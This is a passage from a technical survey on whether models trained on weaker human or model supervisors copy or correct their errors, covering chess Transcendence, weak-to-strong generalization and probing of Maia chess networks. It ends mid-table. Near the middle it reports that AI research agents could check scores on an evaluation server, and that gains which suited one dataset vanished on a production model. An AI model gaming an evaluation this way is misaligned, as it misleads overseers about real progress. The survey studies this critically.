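To find the source of the improvement, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games played at temperature 0.001 by the model trained on players rated up to 1000. In every position, they sampled 100 moves at temperature 1 and graded them with Stockfish.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning after the move | Stockfish's best move | One of Stockfish's top five moves |
|---|---|---|---|
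| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

The lower temperature added about two percentage points on average, which seems small for such a large rise in rating, but it added more than five in some positions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from a few positions. This makes sense for weak players, who often play reasonably until one serious blunder decides the game. If each player blunders in a different place, the model's most likely move avoids most of the blunders, and in quiet positions it matters little which move the model picks.

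The experiment doesn't fully separate the players' errors from the model's own. A network that must infer the position from a list of moves will give some probability to moves no human would consider, including illegal ones (a model lost the game if five attempts produced no legal move). A low temperature removes those moves too, which may explain some of the rise between temperature 1 and 0.001. It can't explain transcendence, though. In the idealised setting, removing the model's own noise would only bring it back to the average of its experts, which, by Proposition 1, is no better than the best of them. To get 500 points above them, the model must also have dropped errors that the players made.

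### Does a lack of diversity explain the third model?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model trained on players rated up to 1500 failed because its data were not diverse enough. On their account, a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with noise added, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player with noise added. The errors that remain at 1500 would then be mostly errors that players share, which a vote can't remove.

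To test this, they measured how varied the players' moves were in each dataset. They sampled a million games from each and kept the positions with more than 100 recorded moves, about 3,000 per dataset. For each position they calculated the entropy of the moves and divided it by its largest possible value, so that 0 means everyone played the same move and 1 means all legal moves were equally common. The average fell from the 1000 dataset to the 1300 and again to the 1500, as their explanation predicts.

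This is weak support. Entropy does distinguish the two positions at the start of this section, since it is 2.5 bits with the six scattered errors and just under 1 bit with the trap. But it is also high when players divide between several good moves and there is no error to correct, as in many openings. Stronger players also agree more often because they make fewer errors, so entropy would fall with rating even if the remaining errors were just as scattered. The measurement also misses most of the middlegame, where positions rarely recur. A more direct test would measure how often the most popular move in a position is an error, and whether this happens more often as the players' rating rises.

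A rival explanation is that the third model failed because its experts were already as good as it could get. Both of the models that beat their experts stopped at about 1500, which may be roughly the limit for a network of this size that plays without a board or any search. Training a larger network on the same games would help to decide between the two explanations, because it would raise that limit without changing the training data.

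Zhang and colleagues also found the effect of temperature outside chess. Language models with between 163 million and 7 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages better at lower temperatures. That experiment had no experts to compare the models with, so it shows the removal of noise but not transcendence. In a simulation that did include experts, five of them sorted random data into ten classes, each using a differently distorted version of the correct rule. A model trained on their labels beat the best of them when the distortions were large and the temperature was low.

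They caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise. In their chess models, the good move was already in the data, and sampling at low temperature only selected it.

### When experts stick to what they know

Proposition 1 assumes that every expert is equally likely to supply the output in every situation. But in most real data, people who know a subject write about it more than people who don't. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) drops the assumption and distinguishes three ways a model can outdo its experts. In skill denoising, the vote among experts cancels their scattered errors. In skill selection, the model benefits because the experts who know a topic produce more of the data on it. In skill generalization, the model combines knowledge from several experts to answer questions that none of them could answer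 alone.

Selection can work even at temperature 1. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of cryptography questions correctly, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, each scores 60%. If each writes half the text on both subjects, a model that imitates them and is sampled at temperature 1 also scores 60%. But if each writes 90% of the text on their own subject, the model scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%.

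Abreu and colleagues prove a condition for this in the case of two experts, a and b. Let r be an expert's expected reward on a question and g the probability that this expert wrote the text about it. The model can beat both experts only if

E[(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)] > 0,

which means that, over the test questions, the better expert on a question also tends to be the more frequent author. The condition is necessary but doesn't guarantee success.

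They tested all three modes with invented facts. They took the structure of a real database and replaced its people, places and things with fictional names, so that no language model could already know the facts. Simulated experts then wrote paragraphs from their own partly false versions of the database, and they trained a language model on the paragraphs.

In the denoising experiment, each fact that an expert didn't know was replaced with a false one chosen at random. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, a small language model, GPT-2, completed over 80% of the facts correctly when it always chose its most likely output. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. About 20 of the 100 experts would state any given fact correctly, while the other 80 would give many different wrong answers, so the right answer was usually the most common. If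 those 80 had given only two or three different wrong answers, one of those would have been more common than the right one.

To test selection, Abreu and colleagues gave experts different areas of knowledge and varied how strictly each expert kept to those areas. Even when each expert knew 1% of the facts, the model came close to perfect accuracy, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew. The researchers present selection as the remedy for shared misconceptions, which they say defeat a majority vote. Their simulation seems easier than that case, because it again replaced unknown facts with random ones. It doesn't show how many knowledgeable experts a model needs if all the others repeat the same falsehood.

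The language model's poor score on TruthfulQA after an ordinary prompt gives some idea of what happens when too few of the examples a model imitates are correct. Many people know the correct answers to those questions, but people who don't know them have written more.

Generalization was harder. Abreu and colleagues asked questions that needed two facts, each from a different expert's area, much as naming the birthplace of a book's author requires knowing who wrote the book and where that person was born. A model with a billion parameters answered 34% of them correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing rules. Wording the individual facts in more varied ways raised this to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%. The experts in this experiment wrote no false statements, so it tested whether a model can combine experts' knowledge, not whether it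 corrects their errors.

### Learning from one weak model

A vote needs several experts, and when there is only one, correction depends on whether the learner can tell the expert's mistakes from the rule the expert was trying to follow. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this case in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using base models from the GPT-4 family. The expert was a small model, which they call the weak supervisor. They trained it on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples. Then they trained a larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. Later research still uses this method.

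To judge the student, the researchers trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers and treated its performance as the ceiling. The performance gap recovered is (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor). A score of 1 means the wrong labels did no harm. EleutherAI, a research group that has run similar experiments, points out that a student that copied its supervisor perfectly, flaws included, would score 0. In one experiment, the supervisor labelled 56.6% of images correctly, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%, so the student recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points, a score of 0.42.

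| Task | Share of the gap recovered by ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks with two possible answers | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the two models were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |

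In the chess task, the models had to give the first move of a Lichess puzzle. The supervisor labelled 50,000 puzzles at temperature zero, which removed its scattered errors and left only the mistakes that were its top choice. Students did better than their supervisors in most pairings. But for a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, because their scores didn't keep up with the rising ceiling.

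Some of the large students did worse after training on a much weaker model's answers than they had done with no puzzle training. The base models had already learned chess from games between players rated 1800 or higher. Training on the weaker model's answers covered up some of that ability, so these students copied errors they would not otherwise have made. Using a chain of intermediate-sized models, each labelling puzzles for the next, reduced the damage.

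Burns and colleagues also measured how often students agreed with their supervisors. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and a student agrees with it 80% of the time, they must share a mistake on at least 10% of the questions. With ordinary training, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so students did copy some errors. But on questions the supervisor got wrong, larger students agreed with it less than smaller ones did. This is surprising because a larger network has more capacity to fit the labels, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues suggest that a smaller model's errors are hard for pretrained models to fit, at least with limited data.

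With more training, students copied more of their supervisors' errors. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell, even within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the share recovered by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct answers. With unlimited data, Burns and colleagues expect ordinary training to end in perfect imitation and a recovered share of 0, as the cross-entropy argument implies. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that the student should avoid excessive training and that the supervisor's quality limits how well the student can do.

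Burns and colleagues changed the loss function to train the student on a mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's own answer, with the student's answer first rounded to yes or no. The student's answer had a weight of up to 75% for the largest students. At that weight, if the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student's answer rounds to "yes", the training target is 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 100% = 82.5%. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this confidence loss raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mostly because the student copied fewer mistakes. It works only if the student's confident answers are usually right, and on some tasks it made no difference or did harm.

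### Which systematic errors survive

The clearest evidence on the kind of error comes from an appendix to the same paper. Burns and colleagues trained linear probes on a language model's internal activations to tell right answers to science questions from wrong ones. The supervisor probe could use only some of the activations, while the student probe could use all of them. The student could therefore have copied every mistake the supervisor made or learned a better rule.

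When trained on the supervisor's real labels, the student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When Burns and colleagues instead used labels that were wrong equally often but on random questions, the student became much more accurate than its labels. They also added random mistakes to one supervisor's labels, and the student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been without them, because it had copied the systematic mistakes but not the random ones.

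This extends the idea of scattered and shared errors to a single expert. The student never saw two labels for the same question, so it could not take a majority vote. It learned a rule from many similar questions, and a mistake that followed no pattern could not become part of that rule. The Transcendence models must do something similar, since most chess positions after the opening occur only once in their data. A model tends to copy the mistakes it can predict from the situation.

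How easily the model can predict the errors also matters. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels for the language tasks, all with the same error rate. When the errors fell on the longest questions, students quickly learned the pattern and began to copy it. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training. In the most extreme test, the researchers put the supervisor's answer in the question itself, so copying it took no skill. The average share of the gap recovered fell to 0.2%, from around 20% on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, it fell to about 5%, from around 80%.

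Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out exactly which errors a linear student copies from its supervisors. A linear student can represent only some patterns. It copies in full any part of the supervisors' error that it can represent, and none of the rest. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5. The student's error is 3 if the larger part of the supervisors' error lies outside what it can represent, and 6 if that part lies inside. The supervisors are equally accurate in both cases, so we can't predict how good the student will be from their accuracy alone.

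A student of this kind needs no extra knowledge to correct its supervisor. It drops whatever it can't represent, which sometimes includes part of the truth. Li and Cai construct two worlds that share the same inputs, supervisor labels and trained students. The student's squared error is 3 lower than its supervisor's in one world and 1 higher in the other. Without some correct answers to check against, an observer therefore can't tell whether a student that departs from its expert's answers has corrected them. The proofs don't cover full fine-tuning of a neural network, which is not linear in the labels.

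*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) includes a simplified model in which the student surpasses its teacher. The student learns the easy features of a task from the teacher and relies on its own earlier training for harder features that the teacher can't capture. This is closer to what we would hope a large language model does, and it may be why OpenAI's larger student models copied fewer mistakes.

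Some systematic errors come from misleading patterns in the data. In photographs, cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, so a weak model may judge the animal partly by its background and fail on a camel in a meadow. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) analyses this problem with a simplified mathematical model and tests the analysis on image tasks. Whether the student beats its weak supervisor depends on the share of exceptions, such as camels on grass, in the supervisor's training data and in the data it labels for the student. If the two shares are equal, the student beats its supervisor once it has enough labels. If they differ, it may fail to do so even with unlimited labels, because further labels from the same supervisor repeat its bias instead of averaging it out. The student's advantage tends to shrink with the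 square of the difference between the shares.

Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by training the student a second time, using only the examples it was most confident about. Like the confidence loss, this gives more weight to what the student already represents and less to the labels.

A student is better able to correct its supervisor's errors if the two models already differ before training. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, repeated the OpenAI experiment with 12 pairs of open models on 15 language tasks. Before training, they measured how much the two models' answers overlapped beyond what their accuracy would predict. The less the answers overlapped, the more the student gained from training, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this reflects differences in accuracy between the models, and the correlation was −0.35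 after controlling for them.

In Goel and colleagues' study, the supervisors averaged 79.2% accuracy, the trained students 82.5% and the ceiling models 86.3%. The students correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right. If the tasks had two possible answers, as in the original experiment, the students gave the supervisor's wrong answer on the other 28%, even though a model of the same size got those questions right after training on correct labels. Some of these may be mistakes the students would have made anyway.

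Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 language models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. This makes correction by voting less promising. If a model learns from the outputs of several such models, more of the errors in its training data will be shared, and taking its top output will preserve them.

Methods for getting more of the student's ability from weak labels have improved, at least on small models. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), two researchers spent seven days refining four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and one with four billion. A team of AI agents then worked on the problem for five more days and recovered 97%. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain that the agents proposed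 their own ideas and ran their own experiments. So on this task the student did almost as well with weak labels as it would have with correct ones. But the agents could check their scores on an evaluation server, which makes it easy to find a method that suits one dataset. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished on a production model.

In all these experiments with language models, the errors came from smaller models. Human errors may be easier to copy, because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and probably represent people's mistakes better than the quirks of a small network. Little correction remained in the test with the answer written into the question, where copying was effortless. Burns and colleagues list the potential ease of copying human errors as one of the main differences between their experiments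 and the problem they care about, which is people supervising models more capable than themselves. They suggested having third-graders supply the labels as a more realistic test.

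## Does a chess model know the better move when it plays a worse one?

The network that Dziwniel and Lu tested played better when they gave it plenty of time on the clock, but its moves couldn't show whether it held information about the better move when it blundered. To find out, researchers have to read or change the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a position. Several have done this with chess models trained on human games.

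### Why predicting a mistake might take knowledge

Suppose two equally common kinds of position both offer a pawn that looks free, but in one kind, taking it loses a bishop two moves later. Strong players take the safe pawn 90% of the time and the poisoned one 10% of the time, while weak players take the safe pawn 90% of the time and the poisoned one 70% of the time. A model of strong players that can't tell these positions apart can do no better than predict the capture with 50% probability in both, and learning the difference would lower its average loss by 0.37. For a model of weak players, learning the difference would lower the loss by only 0.03, because weak players behave much the same way in both.

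Learning to detect poisoned pawns therefore improves a network's predictions only slightly if it is trained on weak players alone, but much more if it must predict players of every strength. A network trained on every strength may then detect a poisoned pawn whatever rating it is given, and still predict that a weak player will take it. But it could also learn to detect poisoned pawns only when the stated rating is high.

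Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) made a more general argument of this kind about language models in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He was answering the claim that a model trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. He argued that training teaches such a model to predict human errors, which can take more ability than making them. An actress who correctly guesses the mistakes of the real person she plays isn't necessarily as error-prone as that person. Some text is also much harder to predict than to write. A person can easily multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but a model reading from left to right would have to factor the product to predict the primes.

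Some replies to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* questioned how much follows from its argument. One commenter objected to Yudkowsky's statement that a GPT's task is harder than being a human, arguing that people also predict what they will see and hear, and that either task becomes almost unlimited if the standard is perfection. Yudkowsky answered that he was only rebutting the claim that imitation can't produce abilities the imitated people lack. Another commenter agreed that perfect prediction would take great intelligence but saw no reason to think real models would get close to it, since they make mistakes their human sources never would. Someone else argued that "imitator" is the better word for predicting what a model will do, because it suggests that the model will fail on requests unlike anything on the internet.

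A later review of the post distinguished two of its claims. The first, that the training task is prediction, is plainly true. The second is that the trained model is a predictor and not an imitator, which the reviewer thought the post hadn't established. This objection matters most for copied errors, because the loss depends only on the probabilities a model outputs. A model that detects the poisoned pawn and one that doesn't will have the same loss if they give the capture the same probability in every position. The training objective can make hidden knowledge more or less likely, but only measurements on a trained model can show whether it is there.

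### A model that estimates skill from the moves

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two networks on 16 million Lichess games to predict the next character of the game record. The larger has 16 layers and 50 million parameters. Neither received a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Linear probes on the larger network's activations still identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for probes on an untrained network of the same size.

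Karvonen then tested whether the network's activations encode the players' skill. A first probe estimated White's rating from the activations between turns 25 and 35, with an average error of 150 points. A probe on an untrained network had an average error of only 215 points, because most of the ratings in the data lay between 1550 and 1900. A second probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time with the trained network and 69.3% with the untrained one. A probe can detect some evidence of skill even in a network with random weights, so the gap of 21 percentage points is a better measure of what the network learned than the 90.5%.

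A probe can't show that the network uses this evidence, so Karvonen changed the activations to see whether the play changed too. Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players to get a skill vector. Adding this vector makes the activations more like those from a strong player's game, and subtracting it does the reverse. The networks then played Stockfish at its lowest level, which Karvonen estimates has a rating of about 1300. Some games began from the normal starting position and others after 20 random moves.

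| Network and start of the game | Score without the vector | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Adding the vector helped a lot after random moves but only slightly in normal games. Karvonen argues that a game that opens with random moves looks like one between very weak players. In support of this, the skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low skill. A good predictor should predict more weak moves in these games, so the network plays them, and the vector partly counteracts this. There is little to counteract in a normal game. The average rating in the training data was 1690, higher than the networks can play, so they were already choosing moves about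 as good as they could find.

The results after random moves are fairly good evidence that the network retains the knowledge to play better when it errs. Karvonen added the same vector in every position, so the vector couldn't have indicated which move was best in a particular one. The network must already have had the ability to find better moves. Much of the necessary information also seems to have been in the activations. A similar vector, taken from the probe and added only at layers 13 to 15, raised the larger network's score to 42.2%, even though the earlier layers had processed the game exactly as they did when the network played badly.

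In both networks, the vector recovered about half of the points lost to the random opening. The networks may have lost the other half because they were unable to play better. Random moves favour neither side on average, but they lead to positions that people rarely reach, and the network has to infer each position from an equally unfamiliar list of moves. That could account for the unrecovered points, but it doesn't explain why a vector built from the difference between strong and weak players more than doubled the score.

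The drop from 69.6% to 11.9% when Karvonen subtracted the vector is harder to interpret, because many kinds of interference would make the network play worse. It hadn't broken down completely, though, since more than 98% of its moves were still legal.

### Positions that Maia-2 solves only at high ratings

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested this in Maia-2, which sorts players' ratings into 11 categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. They ran each position through all 11, always giving both players the same category. They kept the positions in which Maia-2's top move was a mistake at low ratings, switched to the engine's best move at some higher rating, and stayed there at all ratings above it. In 1.15 million of the 2.28 million positions they kept, the move at the lowest rating was a blunder, which they define as losing more than 10 percentage points of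 winning chances. Since the board and the weights stay the same, only the stated rating can explain the change of move.

At a low rating, the network might lose information about the board that it needs to find the best move, or it might keep that information but give it less influence over the move. To tell these apart, Jiao and colleagues defined 172 concepts, each a fact that a program can check from the current position. Most concern a single square, such as whether the player to move has a piece on e4 with more attackers than defenders. Others cover forks, pins, king safety and the arrangement of the pieces. In 93.6% of the selected positions, the high-rated move dealt with at least one concept that the low-rated move did not.

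Linear probes trained separately for each concept and rating category, on data where guessing would be right half the time, averaged about 96% accuracy. For a typical concept, accuracy varied by about half a percentage point between ratings. Probes trained at the highest rating were about 93% accurate at the lowest without any adjustment. The network therefore represents these facts in nearly the same way whether it is predicting a beginner's moves or an expert's.

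Maia-2's design makes this less surprising. A board encoder processes the position without using the rating, so its output is the same at every rating. The rating affects only the two attention blocks that follow, where it changes how the network combines the board features. Those blocks could have discarded the facts at low ratings, but the probes show that they don't.

The models do seem to discard some information about who stands better and by how much. When Tang and colleagues introduced Maia-2, they used probes to look for Stockfish's evaluation of the position inside the model. The evaluation was harder to read after the attention blocks than before them, and harder to read at low ratings than at high ones. Simple facts, such as whether the player can capture the enemy queen, were equally readable at all ratings, which agrees with the later study.

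An evaluation is a better guide to which move is better than a list of attacked pieces. A beginner may notice that a knight is under attack without realising that leaving it there loses the game. The stable probes in *Playing Dumb* show that at low ratings Maia-2 still represents facts such as which pieces are attacked, but Tang and colleagues' results suggest that it has lost some of the evaluation by the end of the network. Earlier on, the encoder represents the evaluation equally at every rating, because the network hasn't yet received the rating.

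### Recovering the better move

Jiao and colleagues then tried to extract the best move from Maia-2's activations at low ratings. Maia-2's output layer turns 1,024 numbers into a score for each possible move. They froze the rest of the network, which left its activations unchanged, and retrained this layer to choose the best move at all 11 ratings. They trained a separate output layer for each of the 71 concepts with enough positions where the best move deals with the concept, while the move at the lowest rating ignores it and blunders.

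Jiao and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't change the output layer. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They found the features most closely associated with each concept and amplified them by a factor of 2 to 20 as Maia-2 processed a position. For comparison, they amplified random features in the same way. The table shows how often each version chose the best move in positions they hadn't used for training.

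| Stated rating | Maia-2 unchanged | Random features amplified | Relevant features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Jiao and colleagues chose the positions so that Maia-2's accuracy would be zero in the lowest rating category and 100% in the highest, so the 14.4% is not its usual accuracy at low ratings. At the ratings where Maia-2 had been getting a position wrong, the retrained layers still cut the blunder rate from 52.5% to 8.0% and the average loss per move from 225 centipawns to 62.

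To check whether the output layers had simply been fitted to the low-rating activations, Jiao and colleagues trained them on activations from the highest rating only, then used them at lower ratings. These layers chose the best move 80.0% of the time in the lowest band, and their accuracy in every band was within 2.9 percentage points of that of layers trained on all ratings. The information they use to pick the best move at a high rating is therefore also present at a low one.

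### Does recovering the move show that the network had it?

An output layer retrained on correct answers may have learned something from them that the network didn't know. Jiao and colleagues reply that a linear layer can only reweight information already in the activations. That is true, but that information may be much less than a preference for the better move.

One output layer is for positions in which more pieces attack an enemy piece on e5 than defend it. In all of its training positions, the best move captures that piece. The layer could therefore do well by raising the score of every move that lands on e5. It would need very little information about whether the capture is sound, because the selection removed the positions where capturing is wrong. A layer trained only at the highest rating could learn the same shortcut and apply it at the lowest.

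The shortcut would also explain another finding by Jiao and colleagues. When they used an output layer trained for one concept on positions that tested other concepts, it did worse on average than unchanged Maia-2 in every band but the lowest. They take this as evidence that the retraining did more than produce a stronger player, and that what it recovered was specific to each concept. The result does rule out a general improvement, but a set of narrow shortcuts would produce it too. A stricter test would add positions in which the piece on e5 is poorly defended but capturing it is a mistake. A layer that had learned only to capture on e5 would get these wrong.

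Amplifying features is less open to this objection because it keeps the original output layer and supplies no moves. The researchers still choose a concept that they know the best move deals with, and they set the amplification strength that produces the most best moves on training positions. This is like a coach who tells a pupil to look at the knight but leaves the pupil to work out the move. Since amplification multiplies existing activity, the low-rating activations must already contain some trace of the concept. Amplifying it often changed a blunder into the best move, but even with amplification, Maia-2 missed the best move in 57% of the positions in the lowest band.

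Neither experiment tests whether Maia-2, at a low rating, represents the best move as better than the blunder. Maia-2 has another output that predicts the result of the game, so an experimenter could play each move and compare the predictions. This output may be too unreliable, though. When Johnson tested it on blitz games, its predictions separated the eventual winners from the losers no better than chance.

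The choice of positions also limits the conclusions. Maia-2 finds the best move in all of them at high ratings, so its weights were certain to contain the ability. The results can't show how many of its mistakes it makes despite having that ability. Positions of a broader type, where Maia-2 goes from any mistake to the best move as the rating rises, made up about 22% of those that Tang and colleagues tested.

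Johnson's results on tactical puzzles suggest that many other mistakes have a different cause. On 74,424 Lichess puzzles, Maia-2 found the correct first move 63.7% of the time when predicting players at the lowest rating and 66.1% at the highest. Predicting a weak player therefore explains few of the failures, and inability probably explains most of them. Maia-2's rating categories end at 2000, which may lower its score at the highest rating.

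Jiao and colleagues state several limits of their work. Their concepts describe the current position and leave out planning several moves ahead, which is a large part of chess skill. Maia-2 uses the same output layer at all ratings and doesn't give it the rating, so that layer can't be where the model normally adjusts its play, even though retraining it brings back the better moves. They don't claim that skill conditioning works only by changing how the network uses what it represents. They also say their results don't show that language models work the same way, or that a model's weaker outputs reflect deliberate concealment.

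### Does a higher rating change the computation too?

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, which combines the rating with the board at the start so that every layer can use the rating. The version Litman used has eight layers, each with 16 attention heads, which are components that move information between squares. Litman removed the output of one head at a time and measured how much the score of a chosen move changed, repeating this for all 128 heads at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500. Litman then used these changes to calculate the average depth in the network of the heads that affected the move.

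The heads that mattered lay deeper at higher ratings. For knight forks that attack the king and queen together, the average depth increased at each of the 18 steps, by 0.88 of a layer in total. For forks by pawns, bishops and rooks, it increased by a little over half a layer. The depth also increased for blunders, by 0.2 to 0.3 of a layer, even though the network gave them lower probabilities as the rating rose. So greater confidence in good moves doesn't explain the change alone.

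For knight forks, the effect of two late heads grew four- to eightfold between the lowest and highest ratings, where they accounted for 30% of the total. One of them seems to link valuable pieces to the squares from which a knight could attack them. An early head that helps with all kinds of fork had roughly the same effect at every rating. Litman tentatively suggests that the network uses this simple early calculation at low ratings and adds more specialised ones at high ratings.

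If that is right, some of a chess model's knowledge may be in its weights but not in its activations when it plays a weak move. The model could work out the fork, but at a low rating it wouldn't. That differs from what Jiao and colleagues describe, where the network has the information but gives it little influence. Litman's measurements don't show which of these happens in Maia-3, because a head will have little effect on a move's score whether it stops computing anything useful or later layers don't use its result.

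The fork figures also come only from positions where Maia-3 chose the fork at every rating, so they include none where it missed one. A more informative test would be to train probes on the two late heads in positions where Maia-3 finds the fork only at high ratings. If the probes detected the fork as well at low ratings as at high ones, the network would be computing the fork but not using it.

### Networks trained only on weak players

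If Maia-2 encodes information about better moves at low ratings because it is also trained to predict strong players, a network trained only on weak players' games should encode less of it. The original Maia models allow this comparison, because Maia 1100 was trained only on weak players' games and has no higher rating setting. It could still encode more than its moves show, since its training slightly rewards detecting traps and the players it copies often play good moves.

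In Tang and colleagues' mate-in-one position, Maia 1100 found the mate and Maia 1700 missed it, so the weaker model may not always know less. When Maia-2 predicted the moves of players rated 1100, it gave the mate a probability of 22% and preferred another move. The mate was its top move from 1500 upwards, and the probability rose to 45% at 1900. Maia 1100, which was trained only on weak players, therefore chose a move that Maia-2 chose only for stronger ones. But this is a single position, and the separate Maia models are erratic.

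The Transcendence model that outplayed its experts, who were rated up to 1000, is better evidence. When it blunders at temperature 1, it has often assigned a higher probability to a better move. But as in the knight example, that probability may only reflect how common the move is.

The comparison would be more useful if someone repeated the experiments in *Playing Dumb* on Maia 1100, using the same positions and concepts. If new output layers recovered the best move about as often from Maia 1100 as from low-rated Maia-2, the 82.8% would come mostly from facts that any chess network represents, or from the retraining itself, and little from what Maia-2 learned from strong players. If they recovered it much less often from Maia 1100, Maia-2 would be retaining knowledge that a model of weak players doesn't have.

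ChessMimic's separate networks don't offer the same comparison, because those for the weak bands learned from good players first. Johnson trained only the network for players rated 1800 to 1900 from scratch. The other 13, including the one for players rated below 1000, started as copies of it, and Johnson fine-tuned each with one or two passes through its own band's games.

That network found 52.6% of the correct moves on the tactical puzzles, compared with 72.1% for the network it was fine-tuned from. Johnson suggests that it may be imitating players who miss tactics, or that difficult tactics are too rare in those players' games for it to handle them well. Fine-tuning may also have hidden some of the original network's ability without removing it from the weights, as happened to some of OpenAI's chess students when they trained on a weaker model's answers. Researchers could check this by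 briefly retraining the network on strong players' games and seeing whether it improves faster than a network that had only seen weak players' games.

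## How far does asking for more skill improve an imitator?

Skill conditioning lets a user ask a chess model for a stronger player's moves by entering a higher rating, even one that no human has reached. Changing this one input would be an easy way to get expert play from a model trained on ordinary players, but it works only if the model has learned how play changes with rating and can work out the moves that stronger players find.

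### What a stated rating can promise

Allie and Maia-3 turn a rating into a vector, a list of numbers that the network receives along with the position. The simplest design would learn a separate vector for every rating. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues rejected this for Allie because few games involve players at any exact rating, and because separate vectors don't show that a 5-point difference is smaller than a 500-point one. Allie instead learns two vectors, a weak one for a rating of 500 and a strong one for 3000, and mixes them. For a rating k, the mixture is

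e(k) = γ × weak + (1 − γ) × strong, with γ = (3000 − k) / 2500.

Monroe and colleagues used the same method in Maia-3 but placed the weak vector at 0 and the strong one at 5000, so γ = (5000 − k) / 5000.

| Stated rating | Allie: weak and strong | Maia-3: weak and strong |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 60% and 40% | 70% and 30% |
| 2500 | 20% and 80% | 50% and 50% |
| 3500 | −20% and 120% | 30% and 70% |

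A rating of 3500 looks like an ordinary mixture in Maia-3 and requires a negative weight in Allie, but it is equally far outside both models' training data, because human ratings run from about 500 to 3000. Maia-3 was therefore trained on mixtures with roughly 10% to 60% of the strong vector. Monroe and colleagues describe that vector as engine-level, but Maia-3 never received it unmixed, so training did not directly constrain how the network responds to it on its own. Data are scarce even near the top of the human range. Only 205 of the 884,049 positions in Allie's test set have a rating above 2850.

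A network might still continue a trend it had learned. Suppose that in some position 50% of players rated 1500 find the best move, 73% of those rated 2000, 88% at 2500 and 95% at 3000. The odds of finding the move grow by the same factor with every 500 points. If the network continued this pattern, the probability would reach 98% at 3500 and 99.9% at 5000. Asking for a higher rating would then remove errors that strong players already make less often. It would not help the network find a move that players of every rating overlook, because there is no trend to continue. It could also exaggerate habits that are common among highly rated players but don't make them stronger, such as playing a fashionable opening.

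In the best test of its strength without search, Allie still played within the human range. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues set one version's stated rating to 2500 for every opponent and had it always play its top move. Against players rated about 2500, it performed like a player rated 2260. Another version, which had about the same stated rating in those games but sampled its moves at temperature 1, performed at 2136, so the extra 124 points came from always playing the top move. The top-move version still lost 75% of its games against players rated above 2400.

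### Better games or a higher number?

Johnson tested ChessMimic and Maia-2 on the same tactical puzzles, which allows a comparison between two ways of asking for skill. To get stronger play from ChessMimic, a user switches to a network trained on better players' games, while with Maia-2 the user changes only the stated rating. Johnson ran all the puzzles through each of the 14 ChessMimic networks, with a comfortable 120 seconds on the clock, and then through Maia-2 at the middle rating of each network's band.

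| Players to predict | ChessMimic | Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1000 | 52.6% | 63.7% |
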